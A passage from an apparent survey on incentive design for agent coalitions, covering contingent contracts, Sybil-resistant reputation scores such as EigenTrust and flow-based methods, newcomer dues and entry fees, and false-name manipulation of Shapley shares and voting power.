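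Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers payments that depend only on the traders' reports. Yoon (2019) shows in *Bilateral trading with contingent contracts* that the impossibility can disappear if payments also depend on the good's realised value. In his example, the seller's valuation lies between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 0 and 2. If the buyer pays the seller cash plus a royalty of at least 4/7 of the realised value, the two can trade efficiently without a subsidy and without either expecting to lose.

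The royalty works because a buyer that understates its valuation still has to pay according to the true one. It helps only if some buyers value the good more than any seller could, since otherwise the royalty would have to be 100%. Yoon's finding suggests that some coalitions need not settle for the near incentive-compatibility of Blankenburg and colleagues if they can wait for a result whose value everyone can measure, such as sales revenue. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, continue this line of research by asking when two agents can trade two assets efficiently without a subsidy.

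### Who decides whether the task succeeded

All these payments depend on an honest verdict about the result. A client that acts as the centre can gain by calling a success a failure, and it gains more when every agent is paid this way. In the two-agent example with a constant of 0.6, the client pays each agent 0.4 after a success and collects 0.6 from each after a failure. A false verdict therefore saves the client 2 on a task worth 1, and would save it 10 if there were ten agents.

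Ramchurn and colleagues reply that a client wants its contractor to stay in business for the next task, so the client has a strong incentive to report a success. This is plausible for a client that needs the same contractor again, but much less so for one with a one-off project. The argument also relies on future dealings to keep the client honest, although the mechanism treats each round as separate.

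Without a reliable verdict, an efficient mechanism is unlikely to exist. The 2016 paper by Zhao and colleagues applies a theorem of Jehiel and Moldovanu to this situation. Suppose other agents' information can change which of two coalitions is the better choice, and an agent's success is worth twice as much to the agent in one as in the other. An efficient mechanism can then exist only if that success is also worth exactly twice as much to the whole group, a condition real coalitions would meet only by coincidence.

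Uncertainty about other members is a problem even when the centre sees every result. Porter and colleagues give an example of two agents who carry a package in turn, where the second can start only if the first succeeds. Each leg costs 1 and has a 50% chance of success, and delivery is worth 20. The second agent's contract gives it an expected profit of 2.5. If the first agent is certain to fail and has lied about it, the second never starts work and loses 2 every time. It would do better to lie too, claiming that it cannot carry the package, so that the centre chooses another route. When tasks depend on one another in this way, honesty is best only if the others are honest.

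### Collusion and extra identities

The proof that honesty is best covers one agent at a time. If the centre uses the more precise constant, which depends on the others' reports, agents can raise one another's pay. In the example with ten agents and a task worth 100, suppose an agent that doesn't get the task reports 0 instead of 0.8 about the best candidate. That candidate's trust value falls to 0.72, still above the runner-up's 0.70, so it keeps the task and still succeeds 80% of the time. But the constant for each of the other eight agents without the task falls from 72 to 64, so their expected pay doubles from 8 to 16.

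The liar's own pay does not change, so a small bribe would be enough to persuade it to lie. A constant fixed in advance prevents this, but it either raises payments or causes some participants to drop out.

The payments also appear to reward Sybil identities. This is an inference from the formula, because Ramchurn and colleagues assume a fixed set of agents and do not discuss the problem. In the two-agent example with a constant of 0.6, each agent expects 0.2 whether or not it does the work. An agent that registers nine extra identities would expect ten such payments, or 2 in total, for a task worth 1, without lying about anyone's reliability. If it could also abandon the extra identities after a failure instead of paying 0.6 for each, it would expect even more.

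The more precise constant limits the total cost, but the manipulator still gains. Suppose one of the ten agents that didn't get the task adds ten identities that copy its reports, so each of the 20 identities has a weight of one twentieth. The expected pay for each identity without the task then falls from 8 to 4. The manipulator has eleven of these identities, so its total expected pay rises from 8 to 44, while each honest agent without the task loses half of its expected pay.

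The centre could give new identities no weight in the trust value. With the more precise constant, an identity with no weight and no task has an expected payment of zero, so creating more of them would not be profitable. But honest newcomers would also earn nothing for their reports, and the centre would not benefit from what they know about the candidates. The original rule of Porter and colleagues pays only agents that receive a task, so it does not pay idle identities, but it cannot use what agents know about one another.

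## Fake endorsers in scores computed from a network of ratings

A centre that gives new identities no weight must decide when to start giving them weight. One solution is to weight the ratings an agent gives by that agent's own reputation score. Each score then depends on other scores, so the centre has to compute them all together, using a graph in which the agents are points and each rating is an arrow from the rater to the agent it rates. A manipulator can add arrows to this graph by creating Sybil identities.

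### How EigenTrust computes scores

EigenTrust is a method for scoring the members of file-sharing networks. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) describes it as a close relative of PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Each agent rates every other agent by the number of good dealings they have had minus the number of bad ones, then scales its ratings to sum to 1. Suppose four contractors rate one another as follows.

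| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Rating of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

In each round, every agent passes on its current score to the agents it rates, in proportion to its ratings. EigenTrust also reserves a fixed share, here 20%, for pre-trusted agents, which the designers choose in advance:

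new score of j = 0.8 × sum over i of (score of i × i's rating of j) + 0.2 × (j's share of the pre-trusted weight)

Suppose A is the only pre-trusted agent and every agent starts with a score of 0.25. After one round, A's score is 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4) + 0.2 = 0.38, and D's is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.04. The scores soon stabilize.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
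| Round 1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Round 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Round 3 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Final | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

An agent's final score is the share of time a visitor would spend there if it followed ratings at random and jumped back to A one step in five. The scores always sum to 1, so they rank the agents but are not probabilities of success, and a client can't multiply them by a task's value to find out what a coalition is worth.

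### What Sybil identities add

Suppose D creates ten Sybil identities that rate only D, and D rates only them. Any weight that reaches D now goes back and forth between D and its Sybils until the next jump. The damage depends on where the jumps lead, so the table compares a version that shares the 20% equally among all identities, as PageRank does, with one that gives it all to A.

| Who receives the 20% | | A | B | C | D | Ten Sybils together |
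|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Before | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.11 | – |
| Everyone | After | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| A only | Before | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | – |
| A only | After | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In the first version, each Sybil receives a share of the jumps and passes most of it to D, which moves from last place to first. With enough Sybils, D's score approaches 0.44 and the honest agents' scores approach zero. In the second version, the Sybils receive weight only through D. D's score doubles but D remains last, and ten Sybils help it no more than one would.

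An agent that already has a good score can do more. If C creates a single Sybil and the two rate only each other, C's score rises from 0.30 to 0.37 and A's falls from 0.40 to 0.24. C and its Sybil, which scores 0.30, now both outrank the pre-trusted agent.

The protection also depends on who is on the pre-trusted list. If D were the only agent on it and rated only its Sybils, D would score 0.56 and the three honest agents would score zero. Tang objects that it is unclear where such a list comes from and how anyone can guarantee that it contains no malicious agents. In a coalition, the founders are an obvious choice, but choosing them gives them lasting influence over who can join.

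Sybil identities can also lower a rival's score. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) tests this on another score that uses pre-trusted users. When an attacker created as many Sybils as there were original users, the target kept about 40% of its score. This is some protection against slander, but most candidates would lose their place if their score fell by 60%.

### The copying argument

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked whether a better formula could solve the problem. The property they were looking for has two versions. A score is value-Sybil-proof if no agent can use Sybils to give itself or any of them a higher score than the agent would have had without them. It is rank-Sybil-proof if an agent that ranks below another cannot use Sybils to raise any of its identities to the other's rank.

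They proved that no symmetric score is rank-Sybil-proof unless it gives everyone the same score. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are.

The proof works by copying the graph. Suppose D creates Sybils A′, B′ and C′, which rate one another and D exactly as A, B and C do. D rates each copy as highly as the original. Swapping the names of the originals and their copies would leave the graph unchanged, so a symmetric score must be the same for each copy as for its original. D therefore controls a Sybil whose score equals the highest score among A, B and C.

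D can do this knowing only the ratings, so keeping the formula secret is no defence. Limiting the number of Sybils doesn't solve the problem either. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single extra identity is enough to defeat any symmetric score in some graph.

EigenTrust with a pre-trusted agent is not symmetric, because a copy of A would not be pre-trusted, so the theorem does not apply to it. C could still raise its score and overtake A with one Sybil. A safe score has to be asymmetric, and an agent must also be unable to profit from weight that it sends to its own Sybils and gets back.

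### Trust measured from a starting agent

Some asymmetric scores do have this property. Suppose client E rates contractors B and C from its own experience, with weights of 4 and 3. B rates a third contractor, D, with a weight of 4, and C rates D with a weight of 3. E has never worked with D.

One option is to score each agent by the maximum flow that can reach it from E, treating each rating as a pipe whose capacity is its weight. D receives 4 through B and 3 through C, for a total of 7. Another option is to rank agents by their shortest path from E, giving each rating a length of 1 divided by its weight so that stronger trust means a shorter distance. D's shortest path runs through B and has a length of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

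| Contractor | Maximum flow from E | Rank by flow | Shortest path from E | Rank by path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 |

Maximum flow adds up support from independent sources, so D comes first. The shortest path uses only the strongest single chain of ratings, so D comes last, and more recommendations of the same strength would not raise D's score.

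D cannot improve either score with Sybil identities. Flow from E can reach D's group only through the ratings that other agents gave the group, and those have a total capacity of 7. D cannot increase this capacity by adding ratings within the group or by dividing the incoming ratings among several identities. A path through a Sybil is never shorter than the direct one, and splitting a rating of 4 into two ratings of 2 would make each step longer.

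These arguments hold only if the manipulator can neither control nor copy the starting agent, passing trust along a chain never increases it, and splitting a chain never makes it worth more. EigenTrust in effect violates the second condition, because it counts the same weight again each time it returns to D.

Tang describes a variant by Sheldon and Hopcroft that avoids this by measuring how soon a random visitor *first* reaches an agent. In the earlier example with A as the pre-trusted agent, a visitor starting from A reaches D before its first jump back about 19% of the time. D's own ratings only affect where the visitor goes after reaching D, so they cannot change this figure.

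### Raising a score and raising a rank

An agent can also improve its rank by lowering the scores of those above it. In the example with client E, D ranks above B under maximum flow, but much of D's score comes through B. If B withdraws its rating of D, D's flow falls from 7 to 3 while B's stays at 4, so B moves into first place.

This cannot happen under the shortest-path rule. If D ranks above B, then D's shortest path is shorter than B's, so that path cannot pass through B. B therefore cannot affect the scores of agents ranked above it. Loiseau lists both methods as value-Sybil-proof but only the shortest-path rule as rank-Sybil-proof.

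Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe maximum flow as rank-Sybil-proof too. Their result differs because an attack in their model adds identities and links but leaves existing ratings as they are, so B could not withdraw its rating of D. The stricter definition is more realistic for coalition formation, where agents choose what to report about rivals.

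Stannat and colleagues also point out a problem that neither definition covers. If D gives ten Sybils very high ratings, each receives a flow of 7 when E evaluates it separately. None scores higher than D, but D now controls eleven identities with excellent scores. If E needs five contractors and picks the five with the highest flow, all five could be D's identities.

They therefore calculate the ratio of the total score of all the attacker's identities to the score that a single agent would have earned by the same honest work. For maximum flow, this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds Sybils. They also used this measure to correct an earlier theorem by Seuken and Parkes, who accepted the correction. The theorem had seemed to show that any score meeting three reasonable requirements must allow attackers to gain infinitely more work than they contribute.

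E could limit the damage by calculating the flow into the whole group it plans to hire. D and its ten Sybils together receive only 7, no more than D alone. B, C and D together also receive 7, because that is all the trust E has given out. This test would therefore stop Sybils from raising a group's total, but it would not show whether a group contains any.

### Members who disagree about a candidate

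A score that starts from the evaluator differs for each evaluator. Suppose another client, F, rates B at 1 and C at 5, and plans to form a coalition with E that will admit one contractor.

| Contractor | Flow from E | Flow from F | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 4 |

E prefers D and F prefers C, although both use the same formula and the same honest ratings of contractors. If they used shortest paths, E would prefer B, and F would still prefer C. Such disagreements are hard to avoid because, by the theorem, a common score that treats all agents alike is open to the copying attack.

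E and F could combine their scores, for example by taking the lower of the two, which would select D. As long as E and F are both honest, D still cannot use Sybils to raise its combined score, because it cannot raise either individual score. But every new member of the coalition also becomes an evaluator, and a dishonest one could veto any candidate by giving it a low score. If the members added their scores instead, a dishonest member could get its own Sybils admitted by giving them very high scores.

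Alternatively, they could agree to use E's score alone. Everyone would then see the same ranking, but E, like a pre-trusted agent, could favour its friends. Newcomers face a problem under any of these rules, because an agent has no flow or path from E until someone in E's network rates it.

### A test on agents' payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies flow scores to a market where AI agents buy online services from one another, often for about a cent. Its data covers 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. Almost nobody in this market leaves reviews, so the scores use payments in place of ratings.

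Anduin scores an unfamiliar provider for a buyer by looking for routes of three payments. The buyer has paid a provider, another customer has paid the same provider, and that customer has also paid the unfamiliar one. A manipulator can create a Sybil customer that pays the manipulator's own service, and this costs only transaction fees because the manipulator keeps the money. But to connect this customer to the buyer, the manipulator has to spend real money at a provider the buyer already uses.

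Ramji and colleagues compare three ways of scoring these routes. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One other customer has paid that provider and the candidate $8 each, and a second has paid them $1 each.

- The maximum flow is 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4 payment.
- The summed flow gives each customer its own copy of that $4 limit, so the first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a total of 5.
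- The amplified flow puts the two copies together and lets either customer use them. The first can then contribute its full 8, which is also the total.

They prove that under all three rules, a manipulator that has spent m dollars at honest providers cannot score above m, however many Sybils it creates.

The test used scores calculated from 90 days of payments and covered 813 buyers who paid a new provider in the following 30 days. It measured how often each score had ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. It then added a fake provider and calculated how much it would have to spend to reach a given rank for all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total.

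| Score | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Collaborative filtering counts how many of the candidate's paying customers share a provider with the buyer. It predicted choices about as well as the amplified flow, but manipulating first place cost 23 times less than under the amplified flow, where a manipulator needed to spend 20% of what the buyers had spent. Maximum flow predicted poorly because it left several candidates tied for 78% of buyers.

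The 20% figure applies only to taking first place with every buyer. A place in the top 25 costs 1.3% of their spending. A manipulator could also take first place with just the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, for $291. This would be profitable if the manipulator could then cheat that buyer of more than $291.

The proof also assumes that the manipulator has no genuine customers. If it has one, the amplified flow seems to allow a much cheaper attack. Suppose that, in the example, the customer who paid $8 to each provider is genuine and there is no second customer, so the candidate's score is 4. If the candidate creates a Sybil that pays one cent to each provider, the formula counts two customers and doubles the $4 limit, which raises the score to 8. The summed flow would rise only to 4.01. The test used a fake provider without customers, so it did not cover this attack.

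Another assumption is that the manipulator owns no provider that the buyer already uses. A manipulator could break this assumption by first running a cheap, honest service that the buyer uses. Its Sybils could then make their qualifying payments to that service, and the manipulator would keep the money.

The test measured how well the scores predicted which provider a buyer would pay next, not how well that provider did the work. A payment counts in a provider's favour even if the buyer was dissatisfied and never came back. About half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. A coalition that needs reliable partners would have to combine such a score with evidence about results.

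### Rings of distinct agents

Separate agents can achieve the same effect as Sybil identities by agreeing to rate one another highly. In the EigenTrust example with A as the pre-trusted agent, suppose C and D agree to rate only each other. C's score rises from 0.30 to 0.37, D's rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and A's falls to 0.24. C and its Sybil had the same scores earlier, with D now in the Sybil's place. The pattern of ratings is also the same, so no formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish the two cases.

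A value-Sybil-proof score is still vulnerable to such a ring, because each member brings trust it earned separately. In the maximum-flow example, client E gave B a rating of 4 and C a rating of 3. If B and C rate each other at 4 or more, each also receives the flow that reaches the other, and both scores rise to 7. Both gain, so neither has to bribe the other. If they also stop rating D, its score drops from 7 to zero.

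The shortest-path rule limits what a ring can gain. A very high rating from B would reduce C's distance from E from 0.33 to just over 0.25, but B is already closer to E and gains nothing. In general, no ring can bring any member closer to the evaluator than its best-placed member already was. The best-placed member would need another reason to take part, such as a side payment or a promise of future work.

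Rings could also make Anduin's scores cheaper to manipulate, because the guarantee covers only identities that the manipulator controls. A manipulator could recruit real customers who have already made the qualifying payments to the buyer's known providers, and secretly refund whatever they pay for its service. It would then spend little beyond transaction fees and bribes.

Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that some methods for detecting Sybils assume that honest agents are well connected to one another and have few links to the fakes. Members of a ring may have many genuine links to honest agents, so these methods could easily miss them. A stricter rule that penalised any close-knit group would catch more rings but also hurt successful coalitions. Contractors who have worked well together for years have good reason to rate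 one another highly and may have few other partners.

A centre could give more weight to agreement between agents from different groups. Prost cites Community Notes on the social network X, which favours notes that users with differing viewpoints rate as helpful. When forming a coalition, the centre would look for good ratings from partners who rarely work with each other. A ring would then have to recruit members in several unrelated groups, but an honest specialist who has always worked in one group would score badly.

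### Taking the lowest of several signals

Prost proposes judging each agent by several signals and using the lowest as its score. A ring that inflates its ratings then gains nothing if another signal, such as recognition from outside the group, stays low. Prost compares this to treating an infection with several drugs, chosen so that resistance to one makes the microbe more vulnerable to another.

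Suppose an agent's score is the lower of two signals, 0.9 for ratings by partners and 0.3 for recognition by outsiders, and the agent can raise one only by lowering the other by the same amount. Its best move is to bring both to 0.6, which doubles its score. An agent that starts with 0.6 on both can gain nothing. In a simple linear model, Prost proves that either some combination of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, or an agent's net gain from manipulation is limited by how uneven its signals were before it manipulated them. Taking the minimum therefore helps only if the designer chooses signals that are hard to raise together.

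Prost tested the idea in simulations of a scientific publishing network where authors rate one another's work. Under the minimum rule, networks of fake identities, rings of colluding authors and floods of machine-generated papers all lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale. But the rule also made honest authors' ranks match the quality of their work less closely. For example, an honest agent with signals of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 ranks below one with 0.4 on all three, even if the low signal only means that few outsiders have seen its work.

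The proposed system also lets participants stake some of their reputation on an assessment of someone else's work, and lose it if later evidence proves them wrong. In the simulations, the evidence needed to settle a criticism was seldom available. Participants who warn others about a bad author would therefore often never be proven right.

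## Abandoned and split identities

Flow and shortest-path scores stop an agent from gaining through endorsements by its own Sybil identities. An agent can still cheat under one identity and carry on under another, or join a coalition under two identities and collect two shares, because neither requires a fake endorsement.

Whitewashing lets a cheat return under a new name, so partners cannot punish a cheat more severely than they treat a newcomer. In the earlier example of exclusion, a place in a good coalition was worth 2 per round, the discount factor was 0.9, and a cheat excluded for ten rounds lost 11.7. If partners admit strangers after two rounds, a cheat who whitewashes loses only 3.4.

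### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) use a repeated game to study this problem. Agents meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the agents. Everyone can see what each identity has done, but anyone can take a new identity for free.

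With permanent identities, agents could cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A defector would gain 1 and then lose 2 in the next round. With free identities, the defector would return as a newcomer and lose nothing.

The agents could instead threaten to defect forever after anyone's first defection. A new identity would then be useless because nobody would be left to cooperate with. But a single malicious agent or honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

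A more robust solution is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. When a newcomer meets a veteran with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran defects in a fraction q of rounds, chosen by a public random signal. Veterans cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers.

To see how large q must be, consider a veteran that defects against another veteran and returns under a new name. It gains 1 now, and it is still in the game next round with probability 1 − α. If that is a round for dues, it loses 2 if it meets a veteran, who would otherwise have cooperated. It loses 1 if it meets a newcomer, whom it could otherwise have exploited. In a large population, about a fraction α of the others are newcomers, so the average loss is 2 − α. Defection does not pay if

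(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1.

If α is 0.1, agents stay for ten rounds on average, and veterans must exploit newcomers in about 58% of rounds. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1, which lowers the average payoff from 1 per round to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must on average expect sufficiently higher payoffs than newcomers to make starting over under a new identity unattractive. The least wasteful way to create this gap within the game is for veterans to exploit newcomers, since the veterans then receive part of what the newcomers lose. If newcomers played for low stakes at first, nobody would receive what they gave up. Veterans also cannot spare honest newcomers by exploiting them only after a round with defections, because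 in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

Dues take various forms. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. In a coalition, a newcomer might work for a smaller share until it has a record. Both arrangements put honest newcomers at a disadvantage because any newcomer might be a whitewasher.

### What a fresh start has to cost

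An entry fee can replace the dues. In this game, a defector gains 1 and must pay the fee F again if it is still present in the next round, so the fee must satisfy (1 − α) × F ≥ 1, which means at least 1.11 when α = 0.1. Agents can then cooperate with newcomers from the start, and the fee wastes nothing because it only moves money. But an agent that expects to stay for a single round would pay 1.11 to earn 1, so it stays away.

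The fee must rise with the amount an agent can gain by betraying its partners. In the coalition example with a discount factor of 0.9, if that gain is 10, the fee must be at least 10/0.9, or about 11.1. An honest agent that gains 2 per round from membership needs eight rounds to recover this after discounting, so the fee excludes an honest agent that can offer only five rounds of work.

Differences in wealth make the problem worse. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to poor agents as to rich ones. If the fee has to cost a rich agent the equivalent of 1.11, it must be 111, but a poor agent expects to earn only 10 during its whole stay and will not pay more than that. A fee of 10 costs a rich agent the equivalent of 0.1, which it would pay after every defection. The best compromise may exclude some poor agents and still fail to deter the richest.

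Sharing the fees among existing members would return the money, but it would also give agents a reason to stay after they had lost interest in the work. No entry fee deters an agent in its last round, because the agent won't need another identity.

### Deposits and identities for life

The other remedies need more help from outside the score.

| Remedy | What it needs from outside the score | Honest agents it burdens most |
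|---|---|---|
| Dues | Nothing beyond the public record | All newcomers |
| Entry fee | A way to collect payments | Poor agents and those with little work to offer |
| Deposit | Someone to hold the money and judge misconduct | Agents without cash and those that fail through bad luck |
| One identity for life | An issuer that can recognise each applicant | People who want to keep some activities separate |
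| Proof of personhood | A reliable test that each person registers only once | People who cannot or will not take the test |

A deposit costs an honest agent less than a fee because the agent gets its money back. To deter a betrayal worth 10, the deposit must also be 11.1, but tying up this sum for one round costs an honest agent only 1.1. Membership gains the agent 2, so even an agent with one round of work to offer can join if it can raise the money. If the centre keeps the deposit until someone has checked the work, the deposit also deters betrayal in an agent's last round.

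However, deposits require someone to tell misconduct from bad luck. If the centre keeps the deposit after every failure, an honest agent that fails one time in ten loses another 1 per round on average. Membership then costs it 2.1 per round, so it stays out. Friedman and Resnick see the need for such an authority as the main disadvantage of deposits on the internet, where people often distrust authorities.

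Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one certified pseudonym for life in each arena, such as a marketplace or a group of forums. Agents refuse to cooperate with uncertified names, so everyone has a reason to use the certified one. A bad record then stays with its owner, and agents can trust newcomers without charging them anything.

The issuer can sign a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. In Friedman and Resnick's illustration, the applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The issuer checks who the applicant is and that this person has not applied before, then signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same with encryption keys. The issuer could still guess who owns the pseudonym if the applicant used it immediately,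 so it is safer to wait a random time first.

This method fails if people lend or sell their real identities. A larger arena links a bad record to more of its owner's activities, but it also links activities the owner may want to keep separate, such as posts in a support group for alcoholics and business dealings.

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. It might come from a biometric scan or a meeting in person. It is less useful when the agents are firms or programs, because one person can own many of them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, therefore propose tying each AI agent's identity to a responsible user and to the code it runs. This would also make it harder to put different code behind a name with a good record. They measured how much computing verification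 took in a prototype and simulated attacks on the associated reputation score, but left calibrating the punishments for later.

*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines deposits with exclusion. Each AI agent deposits tokens before it starts work. When a blockchain program detects that an agent has filed dishonest reports about others, the program takes some of the agent's tokens, lowers its reputation score and eventually bars it from future coalitions. Honest reporters get better access to coalitions and may receive tokens.

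Neither experiment tested whether these penalties deter anyone. In one, eight agents working together on common-sense questions about the physical world were 17.1% more accurate than the best alternative method. The other measured how well the system detected abnormal behaviour. Hu and colleagues state that honest reporting becomes an equilibrium over repeated rounds, but they do not give the payoffs needed to check this. Exclusion also adds little if a barred agent can register again. The agent would only forfeit its tokens and repeat whatever newcomers have to go through, so the system would still need one of the identity checks above.

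### Collecting two shares

An agent that can easily create identities can also use them to take a larger share of a coalition's gains. Suppose a project worth 90 needs wiring, plumbing and roofing. An electrician can do the wiring, and a builder can do the other two jobs. Neither can earn anything alone, so the Shapley value gives them 45 each. If the builder registers as both a plumber and a roofer, the coalition appears to have three members, all of them essential. Each gets 30, so the builder gets 60 for the same work.

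*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, by Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, uses a game like this to prove that no division rule can prevent such gains if it always pays out the full value and treats agents with identical contributions equally. Equal treatment requires a half each with two members and a third each with three, so an agent that splits into two identities raises its share from a half to two thirds. An entry fee of more than 15 per identity would remove the gain here, but the necessary fee depends on the value of the project.

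Agents can also gain by merging. Suppose a house worth 90 needs wiring and a heating system, which can be either a gas boiler or a heat pump. The only workers available are an electrician, a boiler fitter and a heat pump fitter. The Shapley value gives the electrician 60 and the fitters 15 each. If the fitters pose as a single firm, they become as essential as the electrician and get 45 between them instead of 30.

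### The anonymity-proof core

Paying for skills instead of identities is one way to prevent both tricks. The centre treats each declared skill as a separate player, calculates its share, and pays each agent the total for its skills. It then makes no difference how agents distribute their skills among identities.

But an agent may now gain by hiding a skill. If one fitter can install both types of heating, it earns 15 for each skill, or 30 in total. If it hides its ability to install heat pumps, boiler installation becomes as essential as the wiring, and the fitter gets 45.

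The anonymity-proof core of Yokoo and colleagues also rules this out. It consists of payment rules that divide the value among whatever skills agents declare, so that no group of those skills could earn more on its own. The rules must also ensure that no agent can increase its total pay by hiding skills.

Such a rule must give up equal treatment. In the heating example, it has to pay the whole 90 to the electrician when both types of heating are available, because otherwise a coalition of the electrician and one type could get more by leaving out the other. It must also pay nothing to a fitter who declares only boilers, because otherwise a fitter with both skills would hide the other one. A fitter who can install only boilers therefore gets nothing, even though the house needs that fitter.

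In some games, no rule has both properties. Yokoo and colleagues show that this can happen even when every set of skills has a stable division, but only with at least four skills. They therefore propose a weaker version, the least anonymity-proof core, which always exists but may let some groups gain by leaving. In *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues (2006) describe another rule that always selects exactly one division, and takes it from the anonymity-proof core whenever that core is not empty.

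The centre also has to specify a division for every possible set of declared skills, more than a million for 20 skills. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) avoids this by calculating the Shapley value once, for all possible skills together, and keeping the same proportions when some are missing. In the heating example, the proportions are 60 to 15 to 15. If only wiring and boilers are available, the electrician gets 72 and the fitter 18, so hiding a skill is no longer profitable.

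This rule always exists, but it is not always stable. When both types of heating are available, the electrician and one fitter together get 75 but could earn 90 on their own. The rule may also give a share to a skill that adds nothing to the current project. Ohta and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid this if it pays out the full value and prevents gains from hiding skills.

All these methods assume that the centre knows the value of every set of skills. They also assume that agents cannot claim skills they lack, because the work would expose them. Reliability is easier to overstate, since one failure does not prove that an agent lied. A coalition that pays for reliability therefore has to rely on records of past work, which agents can also split across several identities.

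### Splitting votes

Suppose three members of a coalition have each succeeded in 18 of 20 jobs. The coalition gives each member one vote per success and divides its gains according to voting power. The Shapley–Shubik index, a common measure of voting power, applies the Shapley value to votes. It is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which a member's votes bring the total up to the number needed for a decision. The Banzhaf index instead counts the groups that win with a member's votes but lose without them, then divides by the sum of all members' counts.

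*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) shows that splitting can help, hurt or make no difference. The table applies the paper's examples to this coalition. One member, who starts with a third of the power, splits its votes equally between two identities.

| Votes needed, out of 54 | Shapley–Shubik power after splitting | Banzhaf power after splitting |
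|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 45 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 36 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a decision needs every vote, each identity has a veto, so a member who splits into two identities gains power. When it needs only 45 votes, the other two members and either half are enough to pass it, so the halves can replace each other and lose power.

In a group of n members, splitting in two multiplies a member's Shapley–Shubik power by at least 2/(n + 1) and at most 2n/(n + 1). The range is 0.5 to 1.5 for three members, matching the extremes in the table, and 0.18 to 1.82 for ten. Splitting can at most double a member's Banzhaf power, and with ten members it cannot reduce that power below about a tenth of its original level.

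Splitting into several identities can raise or lower a member's power. Suppose two members have five votes each. Whether a decision needs six votes or all ten, both members must agree, so each has half the power. If it needs ten, a member that splits into two identities raises its combined Shapley–Shubik power to two thirds. If it needs six, a member that splits into five identities with one vote each lowers its combined power to one sixth.

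Finding a split that increases a member's power is computationally hard in the worst case, but often easy in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 members and tried every division of one member's votes into two whole numbers. In over 95% of games, at least one split increased the member's power as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, although in most settings more than 70% of the splits reduced it. Splitting at random will therefore probably reduce a member's power, but a member that knows the others' votes can usually find a split that increases it.

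In *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) consider games with large members and small members who have one vote each. They show that the large members' combined Shapley–Shubik power is at most twice their share of the votes, however they split. If there is only one large member, it can guarantee itself power equal to its share of the votes by splitting into single votes. The Banzhaf index has no such upper limit, which makes it a riskier basis for dividing gains.

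### Splitting a record

Instead of using voting power, a coalition could pay members in proportion to some measure of their records. Whether a member gains by splitting its identity then depends on the measure. In the next table, one of the same three members has split its record into two identities, each with nine successes in ten jobs. With a single identity, it would receive 33% under every rule.

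| Shares are proportional to | Share after splitting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successes | 33% | Neutral |
| Square root of the number of successes | 41% | Profitable |
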